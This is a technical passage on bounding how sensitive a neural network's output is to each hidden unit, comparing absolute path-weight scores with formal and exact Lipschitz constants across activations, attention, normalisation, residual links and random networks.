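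*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) measures saturation by dividing the absolute value of a unit's current slope by the function's Lipschitz constant. At an input sum of 2, this ratio is 0.07 for tanh and 0.42 for sigmoid. Sigmoid's slope there is 0.105, and its maximum is 0.25. Correcting for the constant removes the looseness in the bound caused by sigmoid's low maximum slope, but not the looseness caused by saturation.

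Biases can keep a tanh network's gradient below the score at every input. Take $y=\tanh(\tanh(h)+2)$, in which $h$ has a score of 1. The inner tanh has slope 1 only at $h=0$, but the input to the outer tanh is then 2, where its slope is 0.07. A negative $h$ brings that input closer to 0 but reduces the slope of the inner tanh. The gradient is largest near $h=-0.67$, where it is 0.14, about a seventh of the score.

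ReLU units can be flat for every input. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, call such a unit dead and give the example

$$y=\text{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\text{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Since $y$ is never negative, the second unit is never on and $z$ is always 0, yet the product of the absolute weights is still $10^6$. Another of their constructions has a steep slope only inside a narrow window. One example is $10^6\,\text{ReLU}(1-\text{ReLU}(h-5))$, which changes only while $h$ is between 5 and 6. If the layers below keep $h$ under 4 for every input, the output is constant. The score of $10^6$ is exact for an unrestricted $h$, but it doesn't apply to the values of $h$ that the network produces.

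A sine unit's slope has absolute value 1 whenever its input sum is a multiple of $\pi$, so the unit doesn't stay flat as the sum grows. But two sine units can cancel at every input. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, two units that share an input have equal outgoing weights $w$ and biases that differ by $\pi$, so one is always the negative of the other. Their combined output is constant, but the shared input's score is $2|w|$ if the incoming weights are 1. Kuang and colleagues build their own networks from pairs of sine and cosine units that receive the same sum. The squares of the two slopes add up to 1, so the two units are never flat at the same time.

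### Functions steeper than 1

GELU, SiLU and SELU break the condition, so the plain score is not a valid bound for them. GELU multiplies its input $a$ by $\Phi(a)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) derives GELU's steepest slope. The slope is $\Phi(a)+a\,g(a)$, where $g$ is the standard normal density, and its derivative is $g(a)(2-a^2)$. The slope therefore reaches its maximum of 1.129 at $a=\sqrt2$ and its minimum of −0.129 at $a=-\sqrt2$. It tends to 0 as $a\to-\infty$ and to 1 as $a\to\infty$.

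If $y=\text{GELU}(h)$, the score of $h$ is 1, but its gradient at $h=\sqrt2$ is 1.129. The excess can build up across layers. Suppose $y$ feeds into a second GELU unit with weight 1 and bias 0.111. Both units then have an input sum of $\sqrt2$ at the same $h$, so the gradient is $1.129^2\approx1.27$. This equals the corrected bound, so no smaller factor would be valid for every GELU network.

| Function | 1 layer above | 3 layers | 10 layers | 30 layers |
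|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.6 | 17 |
| GELU | 1.13 | 1.44 | 3.4 | 38 |
| SELU | 1.76 | 5.4 | 282 | 22 million |

The corrections for SiLU and GELU are small in networks with a few hidden layers. SELU's factor grows much faster because SELU has a steep slope just below 0. That factor is also far from typical, because a network would reach it only if the sums in every layer were just below 0. If all the sums were positive, every slope would be 1.0507, and the product of 30 slopes would be only 4.4.

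Designers can instead change the function to meet the condition. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, divide GELU by 1.1289 and use the result in place of squared ReLU. Dividing squared ReLU by a constant would not make it meet the condition, because its slope, $2a$ for positive $a$, grows without limit.

### Outputs, pooling and normalisation

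Classifiers often pass the output through a sigmoid to turn it into a probability. This multiplies the bound by another 1/4, so a unit with a score of 11 can change the probability by at most 2.75 per unit of activation. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, the bound is informative only for changes in activation below about 0.36. Knowing the probability $p$ gives a tighter bound on the gradient, because the sigmoid's slope at that point is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at $p=0.99$.

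With several classes, the network has one output per class and hidden unit $i$ has a separate score $z_{k,i}$ for each class $k$. The *softmax* function turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, where earlier work had used 1. If a unit scores 3 for one class and 4 for the other, the pair of outputs moves by at most $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ per unit of activation, so the pair of probabilities moves by at most 2.5. For a single probability, the derivative of softmax gives

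$$\left|\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial h_i}\right|\le p_k(1-p_k)\Big(z_{k,i}+\max_{j\neq k}z_{j,i}\Big),$$

which is at most $(3+4)/4=1.75$ in this example.

A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights across an image. It can be written as a matrix with many zeros and repeated entries, so the score applies to it unchanged. Yu and colleagues prune whole channels, which are groups of units that share a set of weights, and score each channel by summing its units' scores. The sum bounds the change in output when no unit in the channel changes by more than 1.

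Max-pooling replaces a group of activations with the largest of them. Its slope is 1 with respect to the largest activation and 0 with respect to the others, so the recursion can treat each member of the group as connected to the pooled value with weight 1. Pintore and Després extend their bounds to convolutional networks with max-pooling.

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's sum, using the current batch's mean and variance during training and normally fixed values in the finished network. With fixed values, it multiplies the sum by $\gamma/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$, where $\gamma$ is a learned gain, $v$ is the stored variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by this factor accounts for the rescaling. For a gain of 2 and a variance of 0.25, the factor is about 4. Leaving out this step can make the score too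 small to be a bound.

Layer normalisation and RMSNorm, which are common in language models, are harder to handle because they rescale a whole layer by a quantity computed from its current activations. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) gives a Lipschitz constant of $g/\sqrt\epsilon$ for RMSNorm with gain $g$, which is 1,000 when $g=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. The steepest slopes occur when all the activations are close to 0, which may never happen in practice. With $\epsilon=0$ there is no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code of LipsFormer, a transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound, uses this setting in one of its normalisation steps. Each activation also affects every normalised value in the layer, so the recursion needs a full matrix of bounds instead of one factor per unit.

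### Residual connections

A *residual connection* adds a layer's input to its output, so that $\mathbf{h}^{(m)}=\mathbf{h}^{(m-1)}+\phi(\mathbf{W}^{(m)}\mathbf{h}^{(m-1)}+\mathbf{b}^{(m)})$. This adds paths of weight 1 that bypass the activation function. In the score, $\mathbf{I}+C|\mathbf{W}^{(m)}|$ replaces $|\mathbf{W}^{(m)}|$, where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. If the second layer of the report's first example had a residual connection, its scores of 2 and 1 would be added to the scores of the units below, raising them from 4 and 6.5 to 6 and 7.5.

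Luo and colleagues prove a more general result for networks whose connections can skip layers in any pattern that has no loops. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most a sum with one term for each route from input to output, where each term is the product of the Lipschitz constants along that route. For a single residual block, this bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the part that the skip connection bypasses.

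Newhouse and colleagues note that adding a 1-Lipschitz block to its input can double the bound at every layer, and does so exactly when the block is the identity. Twelve such layers multiply the bound by 4,096. In a network of $N$ layers, they avoid this by replacing the sum with the weighted average $\tfrac{N-1}{N}x+\tfrac1N\,\text{block}(x)$, which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is. This changes the architecture, so it cannot lower the bound of a network already trained with ordinary residual connections.

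### Gated layers

Many current language models use layers that multiply activations together. A SwiGLU unit, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) defines it, computes two weighted sums of its inputs and outputs

$$s=\text{SiLU}(x_{\text{gate}})\cdot x_{\text{in}}.$$

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which has GELU in place of SiLU.

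The slope of $s$ with respect to $x_{\text{in}}$ is $\text{SiLU}(x_{\text{gate}})$, which has no upper limit. If both sums equal the activation $h$, then $s$ is close to $h^2$ for large $h$, and its slope with respect to $h$ is about 20 at $h=10$ and 200 at $h=100$, so no number computed from the weights alone can bound this slope for every $h$.

Limiting the inputs restores a bound. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the fact that SwiGLU has a continuous derivative, so its slope has a maximum on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The product rule gives a version that fits the score. If the gate sum of unit $k$ never exceeds $G_k$ in size and its other sum never exceeds $V_k$, then

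$$\left|\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial h_j}\right|\le 1.1\,V_k\left|W^{\text{gate}}_{k,j}\right|+G_k\left|W^{\text{in}}_{k,j}\right|.$$

The right-hand side can replace the absolute weight in the recursion. With $G_k=3$, $V_k=2$ and both weights equal to 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.6. If every input has absolute value at most $B$, then $G_k$ is at most $B$ times the sum of the absolute gate weights, and the same calculation bounds $V_k$.

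Pethick's bound for a SwiGLU layer has the same two-part form, with matrix norms in place of single weights. It depends on normalising the layer's input, which caps the input's length at a multiple of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The bound therefore contains a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 64 for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

Some gates use a sigmoid instead of SiLU. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, so the gate can't amplify the value it multiplies. Only that value needs a bound, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, and so a unit change in the gate's input changes the product by at most a quarter of the value's size.

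This kind of bound holds only while the activations stay within the assumed ranges. Ranges measured on a dataset are not enough to bound the effect of removing a unit, because removal can push later activations outside them. Ranges derived from a limit on the network's input avoid this problem if they also account for the removal, but they tend to be much wider.

### Self-attention

*Dot-product self-attention* is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens in a text, each represented by a list of numbers. The layer multiplies transformed versions of each pair of tokens, converts the results into weights with softmax, and gives each token a weighted average of the transformed tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this operation has no Lipschitz constant under any of the standard norms.

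The proof uses a token at 0. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, at 0, 10 and −10, and all the layer's weights are 1. The token at 0 has a product of 0 with every token, so it weights all three equally and its output is their average, 0. Raising this token slightly shifts weight from −10 towards 10. The slope of its output is the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3, which is 67. If the other tokens are at 100 and −100 instead, the slope is 6,667. Moving them further apart can make the slope as large as desired without changing the layer's weights.

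Like gating, attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. Luo and colleagues report two explicit bounds on this constant. The tighter one, by Castin and colleagues, grows roughly with the square of the radius that contains the inputs and with the square root of the number of tokens. For 100 tokens and weight matrices of norm 1, it is about 39 at a radius of 1 and about 3,500 at a radius of 10. Changing the layer can give a smaller constant. Newhouse and colleagues divide the dot products by $d$, the number of entries in each vector, instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. With this scaling, attention is 1-Lipschitz for inputs of norm 1, where the norm is the largest root-mean-square size of any token.

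To bound a whole transformer, Newhouse and colleagues first work out how large the activations in each layer can become, then use those limits to bound each layer's slopes. Their 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required weights so large that the bound rose to $10^{264}$. The largest activation in that network on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, which they take as evidence that the network operates far from the worst case.

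## Small networks where the bound can be compared with the exact gradient

For a large network, nobody can compute the exact constant that the score bounds. Even a rough estimate is hard to guarantee. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved this in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how slowly algorithms for certain search problems must run. Under this hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of $s^{1-c}$ of a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant, where $s$ is the length of the network's description and $c$ is any positive constant. In a network of a few units, one can check every case by hand and see why the bound is loose. Calculations below without a named source are new.

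### The formal Lipschitz constant

The proof of the lemma discards the signs of the path weights and replaces every slope with 1. A quantity between the exact constant and the score keeps the signs but lets the slopes take any values in the activation function's range, whether or not some input produces that combination. The *formal Lipschitz constant* of a unit is the largest size that the gradient formula can reach in this way:

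$$F_i^{(\ell)}=\max_{\mathbf{D}^{(\ell+1)},\dots,\mathbf{D}^{(L)}}\left|(\mathbf{w}^y)^\top\,\mathbf{D}^{(L)}\mathbf{W}^{(L)}\cdots\mathbf{D}^{(\ell+1)}\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}_{:,i}\right|.$$

The name comes from *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, where Wang, Prakriya and Jha define the quantity for the gradient from input to output. They point out that most research on global Lipschitz constants studies this quantity instead of the exact constant.

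In this section, the exact constant is the output's worst-case sensitivity to the unit when the activations in its layer can take any values. It is at most the formal constant, which is at most the score, so the looseness splits into two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{score}}{\text{exact constant}}=\frac{\text{score}}{\text{formal constant}}\times\frac{\text{formal constant}}{\text{exact constant}}.$$

The score can exceed the exact constant because it ignores signs and because it allows slope patterns that never occur. The ratio of the score to the formal constant measures the first effect, and the ratio of the formal constant to the exact constant measures the second.

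Unit 1 of the three-layer network from the proof has path weights 2, −2, 1 and 6, and a score of 11. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the slopes of the second-layer units and $t_1$ and $t_2$ those of the third-layer units. The gradient is

$$2s_1t_1-2s_1t_2+s_2t_1+6s_2t_2.$$

If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, the largest value is 7, which occurs when all four slopes equal 1. If they can lie between −1 and 1, the largest value is the 9 mentioned earlier, which occurs when $s_1=t_1=1$ and $s_2=t_2=-1$.

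To find the largest gradient, it is enough to check the ends of each slope's range. With the other slopes fixed, the gradient changes linearly with any one slope, so its size is greatest at an endpoint. Pintore and Després use the same argument for whole networks and note that the number of cases doubles with every unit. The example has four units above the first hidden layer, so it has 16 cases. The main architecture of Tsang and colleagues has 180 such units, so it has about $1.5\times10^{54}$ cases.

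| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 11 | 16 |
| Formal constant, slopes from −1 to 1 | 9 | 14 |
| Formal constant, slopes from 0 to 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Exact constant with ReLU | 7 | 14 |

The exact constants don't depend on the biases above the first layer. If both first-layer activations are large and equal, all the ReLUs above are on regardless of their biases, and the gradients are 7 and −14. All the looseness in this network therefore comes from signs. The looseness is 1.57 for unit 1 and 1.14 for unit 2, so unit 2 has twice the worst-case sensitivity of unit 1 but only 1.45 times its score.

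### Opposing signs

Kuang and colleagues use the function $\sigma(\mu x)-\sigma(\lambda x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\mu>\lambda>0$, to show how the range of slopes affects cancellation. Two units receive the same input, and their outputs enter the final sum with opposite signs. With $\mu=3$ and $\lambda=2$, the score of $x$ is $3+2=5$. If slopes can range from −1 to 1, the gradient can reach 5, since one slope can be 1 while the other is −1. If slopes must lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible gradient is 3, which occurs when the unit with weight 3 has slope 1 and the other has slope 0. With the identity function, both slopes are always 1 and the gradient is $3-2=1$.

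Choosing specific functions and biases gives exact constants to compare with these limits:

| Output | Score | Formal constant | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x-2x$ | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(3x)-\text{ReLU}(2x)$ | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(3x)-\text{ReLU}(2x-2)$ | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| $\sin(3x)-\sin(2x)$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without biases, both ReLUs turn on at $x=0$, so the gradient is never 3, which would require the first to be on while the second is off. A bias of −2 keeps the second ReLU off until $x=1$, so the gradient is 3 between 0 and 1. The sine version has a gradient of $-3-2=-5$ at $x=\pi$, and the absolute value of this gradient equals the score.

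Signs have a limited effect when there is only one hidden layer above the unit and its slopes lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the sum of the unit's positive path weights and $N$ the sum of the sizes of its negative ones. Each path goes through a different unit in the layer above, so a slope pattern can turn on all the positive paths and none of the negative ones, or the reverse. Therefore

$$F_i=\max(P,N)\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_i=P+N\le2\max(P,N)=2F_i.$$

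The score is at most twice the formal constant, and exactly twice when $P=N$. Unit 1 of the two-layer example has path weights 2 and −2, so its score is 4 and its formal constant is 2.

Adding up $P$ and $N$ separately takes about as much work as computing the score and gives a bound that is never larger than the score. The problem is harder for a whole layer of inputs, because the same slope pattern has to apply to all of them. Wang and colleagues prove that computing the formal constant is MAXSNP-hard when every input can change by the same amount, so even approximating it beyond some fixed accuracy is intractable unless P equals NP. Their semidefinite programming method is guaranteed to come within a factor of about 1.78 for networks with one hidden layer.

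With two hidden layers above the unit, no fixed factor limits the cost of ignoring signs. Suppose a unit feeds four ReLUs with weight 1, these feed another four through the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and all the output weights are 1. The unit has 16 paths, each of weight 1 or −1, and a score of 16. The best slope pattern turns on the first three units in each layer. That leaves seven positive paths and two negative ones, so the formal constant is 5 and the score is 3.2 times as large.

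Similar matrices, called Hadamard matrices, exist for every width that is a power of 2. At width $n$ the score is $n^2$. The matrix multiplies the length of any vector by $\sqrt n$, and a list of $n$ slopes between 0 and 1 has length at most $\sqrt n$, so the formal constant is at most $\sqrt n\times\sqrt n\times\sqrt n=n^{1.5}$. Ignoring signs therefore makes the score at least $\sqrt n$ times the formal constant, which is at least 16 times at a width of 256.

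A method that Pintore and Després adapt from Combettes and Pesquet recovers some of this loss. They write each slope as $(1+\zeta)/2$, where $\zeta$ lies between −1 and 1, and expand the product of matrices. With two layers above the unit, this gives four terms. In three of them, some neighbouring weight matrices have no $\zeta$ between them and can be multiplied with their signs intact. Applying the method to single units and taking absolute values only where a $\zeta$ remains gives

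$$\tfrac14(7+7+7+11)=8\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac14(14+14+14+16)=14.5$$

for the two units of the three-layer network. These bounds are much closer than the scores of 11 and 16 to the exact constants of 7 and 14, but the number of terms doubles with each layer.

### Slope patterns that never occur

The dead-neuron network of Kuang and colleagues, $y=\text{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\text{ReLU}(-1000y)$, has an exact constant of 0 but a bound of $10^6$. The network has only one path, so no cancellation is possible. Its formal constant is therefore also $10^6$, and even a method that handled signs perfectly would give that value.

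The score of $y$ itself, 1,000, would be exact only if $y$ could be negative, but $y$ is never negative in this network. The bound for a hidden unit can therefore be loose either because the layers above can't produce certain patterns or because the layers below never produce the activations that would trigger those patterns.

Biases can have the same effect without any dead units. Kuang and colleagues prove that changing only the biases of a hidden layer with $d$ units can move a network's exact Lipschitz constant between 0 and a value proportional to $d$. For even $d$, their ReLU example is

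$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}(-1)^k\,\text{ReLU}(x+b_k).$$

If every bias is 1, neighbouring terms cancel and $f$ is 0 everywhere. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the positive terms turn on at $x=1$ and the negative ones at $x=-1$. Between these points only the negative terms are on, so the slope of $f$ is $-d/2$.

Kuang and colleagues compare these constants with the layer-norm product, which is $\sqrt d\times\sqrt d=d$ for both sets of biases. The same comparison applies to the absolute-weight score, which is also $d$ because $x$ has $d$ paths with weights of size 1. With $d=100$, the score is 100 and the formal constant is 50. The exact constant can be any whole number from 0 to 50, depending on how many of the 50 pairs have different biases. The input $x$ can also represent a hidden ReLU unit in the layer below, because the steep region includes activations between 0 and 1.

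The same thing happens with smooth activation functions. For tanh, Kuang and colleagues use $m$ pairs $\tanh x-\tanh(x+t)$, which give $x$ a score of $2m$ for every $t$. At $t=0$ the pairs cancel and the exact constant is 0, but at $t=1$ the slope at $x=0$ is $m\tanh^2(1)\approx0.58m$. The two sine units that cancelled in the earlier example add up if their biases are equal, so the biases alone determine whether the score is exact or infinitely loose.

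Kuang and colleagues explain these results as constructive and destructive interference. Biases determine where each unit is steep, and so whether the steep regions add up or cancel. Any bound that leaves out the biases has to hold for the worst arrangement. Wang and colleagues also conclude that finding the true constant requires knowing the biases.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, observe that a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is never smaller than that of the same network with all biases set to 0. When the inputs are large enough, the biases become negligible and the network behaves almost like its bias-free version. In the table above, adding a bias raised the exact constant from 1 to 3, and no bias could have lowered it below 1. This argument needs inputs of unlimited size. If $x$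 never exceeds 4, for example, $\text{ReLU}(x-5)$ is constant, although $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is not.

The number of patterns that occur can be far smaller than the formal constant allows. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and counted the patterns on planes through the origin and two training images. Before training, the count was close to half the square of the number of units, regardless of depth, and it changed little during training. For three layers of 20 units, that is about 1,800 patterns out of $2^{60}\approx10^{18}$.

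These counts are for two-dimensional slices. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for the whole input space is N^d/d!, where N is the number of units and d is the number of inputs. It applies when there are many more units than inputs, so it doesn't rule out any patterns for a network with 784 pixels and 60 units. A small count also doesn't prove that the formal constant is far from the exact one, since the worst pattern may be among those that occur.

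### Width and depth

A ReLU network with random weights shows how fast the bound's looseness can grow. Each hidden layer has $n$ units. The hidden weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a common starting point for training. The output weights are standard normal variables, as in the networks that Dirksen and colleagues study. The estimates of the score below are new, but the gradient estimate follows a known argument.

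The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. For these weights it is

$$\sqrt{\frac2n}\,\sqrt{\frac2\pi}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi n}}\approx\frac{1.13}{\sqrt n}.$$

A unit's score is the sum, over the $n$ units above it, of the absolute weight times the score of the unit above. On average, this makes it

$$n\times\frac{1.13}{\sqrt n}=1.13\sqrt n$$

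times the average score in the next layer up. At a width of 100, scores grow by a factor of 11.3 for each layer further down, and four layers multiply them by about 16,000.

The gradient doesn't grow in this way, because the path weights have random signs. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, squares the sum over paths and takes the average. The products of two different paths average to 0, which leaves the squares of the individual paths. Each hidden layer contributes a factor of $2/n$ for the squared weight and 1/2 for the chance that the ReLU is on, so a path through $K$ hidden layers has a mean square of $n^{-K}$. There are $n^K$ paths, so the mean squared gradient is

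$$n^K\times n^{-K}=1$$

at every depth. Hanin's own theorem uses smaller output weights, and the mean square is then 1 divided by the number of inputs, again regardless of depth.

The table gives approximate values for $n=100$. The scores start in the last hidden layer at 0.80, the average absolute value of a standard normal output weight, so they end slightly below 16,000. The Euclidean bound multiplies the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector (about $\sqrt2$), the largest factor by which each full weight matrix can lengthen a vector (about $2\sqrt2$), and the length of the output weight vector (about 10).

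| Hidden layers above the unit | Average score | Euclidean bound | Root-mean-square gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 102 | 40 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,150 | 113 | 1 |
| 4 | 12,900 | 320 | 1 |

Multiplying a vector's entries by slopes between 0 and 1 can't lengthen it, so the formal constant is never above the Euclidean bound. With four layers above the unit, ignoring signs therefore makes the score at least 40 times larger than the formal constant. The score is also a looser bound than the Euclidean one whenever there are two or more layers above the unit. This is consistent with the earlier result that the sum of the input scores never exceeds the layer-norm product, because that result uses row sums of absolute weights instead of Euclidean norms.

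The gradient is typically about 1, but it could be much larger at the worst input. Dirksen and colleagues studied this worst case for the inputs of such networks. If every input can change by the same amount and all biases are 0, the exact worst-case constant is, up to a fixed factor, the number of inputs times $\sqrt{1+\ln L}$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The square root rises only from 1 to about 2.4 as the depth goes from 1 to 100, while the corresponding bound from the scores grows by a factor of $1.13\sqrt n$ with every layer.

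Dirksen and colleagues' result requires the width to exceed the number of inputs by a factor that grows slightly faster than $L^6$. It therefore applies to the inputs of very wide networks but not to a hidden unit whose layer is as wide as those above it. For many common bias distributions, they prove an upper bound that grows with the square root of depth, still far more slowly than the score does.

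Even the typical gradient is less predictable in narrow, deep networks. Hanin proves that the spread of the squared gradients grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. This sum is 0.04 for four layers of 100 units and 4 for 40 layers of 10 units.

Random weights also make the scores within a layer almost equal. The standard deviation of one absolute weight is 0.76 times its mean. A score adds up $n$ such weights, multiplied by scores that are themselves nearly equal, so its standard deviation is only about

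$$\frac{0.76}{\sqrt n}$$

times its mean. At a width of 100, that is 7.6%. The figure is slightly higher, 9.5%, in the layer just below the last hidden layer, because the scores above it are the output weights, which vary more. Gradient sizes at a single input vary by about 76% across the layer, ten times as much as the scores.

Before training, the small differences in score rank the units of a wide layer by gradient size only slightly better than chance. If one unit's weights have a negligible effect on the slope pattern above it, the correlation between the scores in a layer and the squared gradients is about $0.94/\sqrt n$, or 0.09 at a width of 100. A unit with larger outgoing weights does tend to have a larger gradient, but how the signs of those weights combine matters far more.

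Training can make units' scores differ by much more than the random variation. A unit whose outgoing weights become three times as large as its neighbours' will have about three times their score. The calculation applies to trained networks only to the extent that their weights still resemble independent random numbers.

### Rescaling

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ multiplies its activation by $c$, because $\text{ReLU}(ca)=c\,\text{ReLU}(a)$. Dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ then restores the network's original output, but it also divides the unit's score by $c$.

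For example, the second-layer units of the three-layer network have scores of 4 and 7. Rescaling the first of them with $c=0.1$ changes its score from 4 to 40 and reverses the ranking, but the first-layer scores stay the same. First-layer unit 1 now connects to the rescaled unit with a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, so its score is $0.1\times40+1\times7=11$, as before. Rescaling multiplies the unit's incoming weights by $c$ and divides its outgoing weights by $c$, so the product of weights along any path through the unit is unchanged.

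Rescaling doesn't change the product of weights along a complete path from input to output. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* to bound how much a network's output changes when its parameters change, and they show that bounds without this invariance can be arbitrarily pessimistic. The scores of a network's inputs are invariant because they use complete paths, but a hidden unit's score can change under rescaling because its paths start at the unit and leave out the incoming weights.

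The layer-norm product does change with rescaling. Rescaling the same second-layer unit with $c=10$ raises this product from 36 to 139.5, while the sum of the first-layer scores stays at 27. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large layer-norm products.

Rescaling a hidden unit divides both its score and the gradient with respect to its activation by $c$. Their ratio stays the same, so the score is no looser, and the removal bound $z_i|h_i|$ is also unchanged. However, a ranking by score alone depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each unit.

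Gonon and colleagues remove this freedom in one of their results by rescaling every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have norm 1. In the first hidden layer, this multiplies each unit's score by the norm of its original incoming weights. Rescaling changes the function of a network with tanh or sigmoid units, so the problem doesn't arise there in the same form.

### Large scores with small contributions

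Even an exact score can be a poor measure of a unit's contribution. Suppose the last hidden layer contains unit A with output weight 10 and unit B with output weight 0.5. Scores in that layer are always exact. For an imagined dataset, the table gives the largest change in the output from fixing each unit's activation at 0 or at the middle of its range.

| Unit | Score | Activation over the data | Effect of fixing it at 0 | Effect of fixing it at the midpoint |
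|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.00 to 2.01 | 20.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 to 40 | 20 | 10 |

Unit A has 20 times the score of unit B but accounts for almost none of the variation in the output. It mainly adds about 20 to every prediction, which the output bias could do instead. Unit B changes the output by up to 20 from one input to another, so it does more than A to distinguish between inputs.

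Fixing each activation at a typical value reveals this difference, but setting it to 0 doesn't, because removing either unit has almost the same effect. By the finite-change inequality, replacing $h_i$ with a constant $m$ changes the output by at most $z_i|h_i-m|$. This is at most $10\times0.005=0.05$ for unit A with $m=2.005$, and $0.5\times20=10$ for unit B with $m=20$. Both bounds are exact here and rank the units correctly by how much they vary the output, but computing them requires activations measured on data.

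## Measured gaps between the bound and tighter estimates

A network with hundreds of hidden units has too many slope patterns to enumerate, so researchers compute several upper bounds for the same network and compare them. Pintore and Després make this comparison for the product of absolute weight matrices, which they call $K_3$. Their bounds cover the whole network, from all inputs to all outputs, so they describe a layer's scores together rather than any single unit's score. As before, calculations without a named source are new.

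### The order of the bounds

A bound for a whole network depends on how one measures the size of a change. The $\ell^\infty$ norm of a list of numbers is its largest absolute entry, and the $\ell^1$ norm is the sum of its absolute entries. If $\mathbf{W}^y$ holds the output weights, with one row per output, then

$$K_3=\big\|\,|\mathbf{W}^y|\,|\mathbf{W}^{(L)}|\cdots|\mathbf{W}^{(1)}|\,\big\|.$$

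When the network has one output, the product inside the norm is the row of input scores. The $\ell^\infty$ version of $K_3$ is the sum of these scores, which is the network's 1-path-norm. The $\ell^1$ version is the largest score.

Pintore and Després prove that

$$\text{exact constant}\le K\le K_4\le K_3\le K_*,$$

where $K$ is the formal Lipschitz constant of the whole network and $K_*$ is the layer-norm product. $K$ is at most $K_3$ for the same reason that a gradient is at most a score: the triangle inequality holds for every slope pattern. $K_3$ is at most $K_*$ because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, and because taking absolute values leaves the $\ell^1$ and $\ell^\infty$ norms of a matrix unchanged. The Euclidean norm lacks this second property. The matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ has Euclidean norm $\sqrt2$, but its absolute version has norm 2.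 Pintore and Després therefore define $K_3$ and $K_4$ only for the other two norms.

$K_4$ keeps some of the signs that $K_3$ discards. It is the whole-network form of the bound that gave 8 and 14.5 for the two units of the three-layer example, where each slope was written as $(1+\zeta)/2$. For two hidden layers,

$$K_4=\tfrac14\Big(\big\||\mathbf{W}^y\mathbf{W}^{(2)}\mathbf{W}^{(1)}|\big\|+\big\||\mathbf{W}^y\mathbf{W}^{(2)}|\,|\mathbf{W}^{(1)}|\big\|+\big\||\mathbf{W}^y|\,|\mathbf{W}^{(2)}\mathbf{W}^{(1)}|\big\|+\big\||\mathbf{W}^y|\,|\mathbf{W}^{(2)}|\,|\mathbf{W}^{(1)}|\big\|\Big).$$

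The last norm is $K_3$ and none of the others exceeds it, so $K_4\le K_3$. With $L$ hidden layers, $K_3$ is only one of $2^L$ terms.

An older bound by Combettes and Pesquet, $K_1$, averages over the same terms but multiplies the norms of the separate pieces. It is never below $K_4$, and it can be above or below $K_3$. The three-layer example network shows the whole order if its two first-layer activations serve as the inputs:

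| Quantity, in the $\ell^\infty$ norm | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact constant and $K$ | 21 |
| $K_4$, the average of 21, 21, 21 and 27 | 22.5 |
| $K_1$, the average of 21, 21, 25.5 and 36 | 25.9 |
| $K_3$, the sum of the scores 11 and 16 | 27 |
| $K_*$ | 36 |

### Random networks

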